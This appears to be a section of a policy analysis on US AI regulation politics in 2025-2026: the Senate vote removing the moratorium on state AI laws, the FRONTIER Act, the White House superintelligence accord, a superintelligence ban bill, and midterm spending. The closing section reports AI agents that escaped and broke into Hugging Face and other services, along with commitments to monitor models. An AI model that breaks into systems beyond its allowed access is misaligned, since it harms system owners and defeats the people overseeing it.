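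Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, opponents needed four Republicans. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin rebelled early, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Hawley was among the first to call for scrapping the provision entirely. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that Republican opponents thought their states already had valuable AI laws and that some feared losing broadband grants, two concerns that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

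Republicans outside Washington supported these senators. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, wrote to congressional leaders with 16 other Republican governors. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states also opposed the moratorium. The Texas legislature had just passed protections for children and would not meet again for two years, so it could not have responded quickly to a federal ban. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote to both of her US senators but did not persuade Cruz.

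Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the senator whose position changed most visibly. She wanted to protect laws on children's safety and her state's ELVIS Act, which the country music industry had championed to stop AI from copying singers' voices. The last three days went as follows:

- On Sunday 29 June she agreed with Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt those laws. She partly hoped this would help her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report that Transformer cites. That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not work as she intended.
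- On Monday advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders. The broadcaster Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called her office to change her mind. Late that night she abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole provision.
- On Tuesday, after 4 a.m., the Senate voted 99 to 1 for removal. Cruz voted with the majority. The only vote against came from Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the wider bill.

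Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it, and that Trump had called it a "terrific agreement" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Davis had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral (Broadband Breakfast, 2025, *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State*).

The final vote overstates the opposition. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, which favours overriding state laws, argues that senators agreed to drop the issue for the sake of the larger bill. Cruz's own vote to remove the provision supports this. Once the deal had collapsed, his allies had little reason to defend the provision. The real contest was over the votes of Blackburn and a few other Republicans.

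### Who deserves the credit

Leicht credits genuine grassroots opposition, which reached senators through Bannon and Blackburn, and writes that PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. Campaign groups tell the story differently, and several of them published numbers:

- Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, led a coalition of more than 140 organisations and said its campaigns had prompted over 100,000 people to warn Congress about reckless AI policies.
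- Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to organise more than 130 groups and 260 state legislators, and to gather over 25,000 petitions from voters.
- Encode AI (2025) and three partners led a letter from more than 140 organisations, many of them concerned with children's safety.
- In Common Cause's *Ihr Einsatz hat gerade eine gefährliche KI-Verlosung verhindert*, the German version of a message to supporters, the American democracy group said its activists had sent over 74,000 calls and letters and forced the Senate to act.

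These coalitions probably overlapped, and one person may have contacted Congress through two of them. None of the groups showed which senators changed position because of its messages. Conditions favored letters because a vote was imminent, as in the state experiments described earlier. But Blackburn made her deal with Cruz after weeks of protest from all these groups, so their letters alone cannot explain why she abandoned it a day later.

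In that day, she learned that the exemptions might be worthless, and conservatives she had reason to fear became angry with her. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* records a claim from Bannon's side that his show, War Room, played a key part in her decision. The legal analysis and the angry calls both arrived on the Monday, so nobody can say which mattered more. They probably reinforced each other, because LawAI gave her a respectable reason to withdraw when Bannon and Davis were making it risky not to.

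Leicht is therefore right that trusted conservative voices mattered more than any AI protest group. He overstates the role of popular support when he says it convinced 99 senators, because most of them had no reason to resist once the deal was dead. He also says little about the legal work and coalition-building by LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which may have been necessary, according to Transformer.

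Transformer nevertheless regards the vote as a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, and bets that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, like SB 1047, would have passed. Blackburn's behaviour supports this, because she was willing to suspend most state AI laws as long as those protecting children and musicians survived. After the vote Cantwell spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. SB 53, which became law that September, benefited from a fight that was mostly about issues other than extreme risks.

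### Attempts to undo the vote

Supporters of a moratorium tried again within months. UnHerd (2025) reported in November that technology lobbyists and the Trump administration wanted to add it to a defence spending bill, but Congress did not adopt the moratorium. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override a law like Colorado's.

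None of these has the force of a law passed by Congress. But Colorado's retreat suggests that the threat of a lawsuit can weaken a state law even when the federal government has no clear power to override it.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It is the main bill now before the House that would limit state AI laws, and it covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In exchange, it would stop states from creating new duties for developers in some of the same areas.

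On 19 November Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. Companies want the federal law to override those stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a run of setbacks for them, including a broad AI law that Connecticut's governor signed this year despite the industry's request for a veto. Obernolte has not accepted Trahan's changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have to pass a measure, unlike the opponents of a moratorium, who won in 2025 by blocking one.

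### Voluntary rules from the White House

The conservatives who fought the moratorium then pressed Trump to regulate AI. In May 2026 more than 60 of his allies signed a letter urging him to have the government test and approve powerful AI models before release. The signers included Bannon, Amy Kremer of Humans First and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that most of the White House wanted light regulation, and that even officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring approval.

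Trump backed out of signing an order on AI that month after technology billionaires lobbied him, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). In June he signed one that created a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. The letter may have helped keep the idea under consideration, but the order ruled out compulsory approval, which was the letter's main demand.

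Officials have also kept the details private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has met the standards. In August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to clear up confusion about the rules, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller companies were unhappy with the secrecy. The government has also used stronger powers than the order gave it. In June, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to impose the temporary ban on Anthropic's Fable. Lawfare, a legal publication, argued in October that the overall result was, in practice, a licensing system.

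Next, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

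The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have a committee of independent board members supervise the whole process. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that the agreement created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

At a meeting on 3 December, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. The companies also promised to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan 2026,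 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could keep its promise to hire one by signing a contract by 31 December.

Reformers can still build on the Accord, which says its measures might eventually become law. The FRONTIER Act already includes independent audits, and auditing could become a legal requirement the same way the companies' scaling policies did. But the Accord could also give Trump a reason to tell Congress that no law is necessary.

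### The superintelligence bill

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It includes prison terms for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" that would force an offending company to dissolve. It would also order the destruction of any existing superintelligence and require companies to get approval before deploying other advanced systems.

Some of the bill's support came from inside the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed it. Scholz said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

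The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Sanders will have to introduce it again. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator from Michigan, based his own plan on it. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, intends to propose a separate ban, lasting until safeguards are in place, on models that can improve themselves.

Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would also require companies to disclose and audit the use of AI to build better AI, a practice Casar had called a central target of his bill. Supporters of sweeping demands hope for this kind of effect, but Trahan may have added the requirement because the subject was in the news throughout the autumn.

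### Money in the midterms

Groups for and against stricter AI regulation spent heavily on the November elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules that override state laws, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First, which favours stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that half of the $80 million Public First had raised came from Anthropic.

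Both sides claimed success. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time. Many of its candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate means little and the contested races are more informative.

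| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York House primary, June | Leading the Future: $8 million against Alex Bores. Public First: $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| California House | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
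| Montana House | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican). Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina House, 1st district | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Won the primary, lost in November |
| California House | Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez (Democrat) | Gomez lost |

Guardrails Alliance is a smaller group that also favours regulation. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* gives the amounts that Guardrails Alliance and Leading the Future spent in Montana and North Carolina.

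Leading the Future had counted Buckhout among its early successes. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported in the spring that the super PAC also claimed victories in Texas and Illinois. The winners Public First backed included Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI law, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly beat a progressive challenger in her primary.

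The industry's most prominent success was the defeat of Bores, its most prominent target. But Public First spent almost twice as much on the race as Leading the Future did, so money alone does not explain the result. The victory also caused problems for the industry. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman cancelled a planned donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, later distanced himself from the group.

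Most of the money went into primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising can matter more. By late October, the two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

The Democrats' national victory makes the November results hard to interpret. Graham lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points, but many Republicans with no AI money behind them also lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes strategists from both parties who think AI and data centres hurt Republicans. Those strategists have an interest in saying so, and nobody has compared similar districts with and without AI spending.

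Industry donors also cannot rely on the winning candidates they backed to oppose regulation. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its biggest beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Such donations may still make politicians more willing to listen to the industry. Because bills need 60 votes in the Senate, the industry has to persuade only a minority of senators to block one.

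### Campaigns and events

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in late July 2026, and later admitted that its models had reached four other services. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents. Campaigners had warned of such behaviour for years, but the companies' disclosures gave politicians something specific to respond to, an opening that political scientists call a policy window.

Several responses can be linked to the incidents. In September ten House members from both parties cited the escaped agents in asking their leaders to speed up AI bills (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Sanders's office gave the incidents as the reason its bill was necessary (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The Accord requires companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems. In November House members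 from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, partly to assess the causes of future incidents.

The Accord's wording is better evidence than politicians' statements, because politicians can use an incident to justify something they already wanted. Sanders had called for a halt to new data centres well before July. Trump faced the same incidents and chose voluntary promises. The incidents therefore put the subject on the agenda but did not determine what government should do.

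Segerie thinks that Mythos, a previous Anthropic model, and the company's dispute with the Pentagon did more to alert people to AI risks than any open letter had. But he found that policymakers drew a fairly narrow lesson from Mythos. They worried more about cyberattacks and not much more about biological weapons or losing control of AI. Someone still had to explain how a break-in at one company could be a sign of a larger danger.

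Jacob Coxon and other researchers resigned and issued warnings in September. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, their warnings heightened concern in the weeks before the bill appeared. A resignation is partly an event and partly campaigning, since the person chooses when to leave and what to say. Campaigners can encourage resignations by offering legal help and introductions to journalists. The warnings came so soon after the break-ins that the effect of the warnings alone cannot be measured.

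The EU's Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all became law before July 2026, and senators defeated the moratorium a year before that. None of these successes depended on an incident involving a rogue AI agent. Since the incidents, the federal government has produced many proposals and one voluntary agreement, but no binding law on the most powerful models. Republicans have controlled Congress since then, so the new Democratic majorities will provide a better test of whether the window for passing such a law is still open.

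The FRONTIER Act also shows the value of drafting a bill in advance. Its sponsors introduced it within days of OpenAI's disclosure, so its rules on incident reporting must have been written beforehand. When the ban bill appeared two months later, members of Congress who wanted to respond to the break-ins already had another bill to support.
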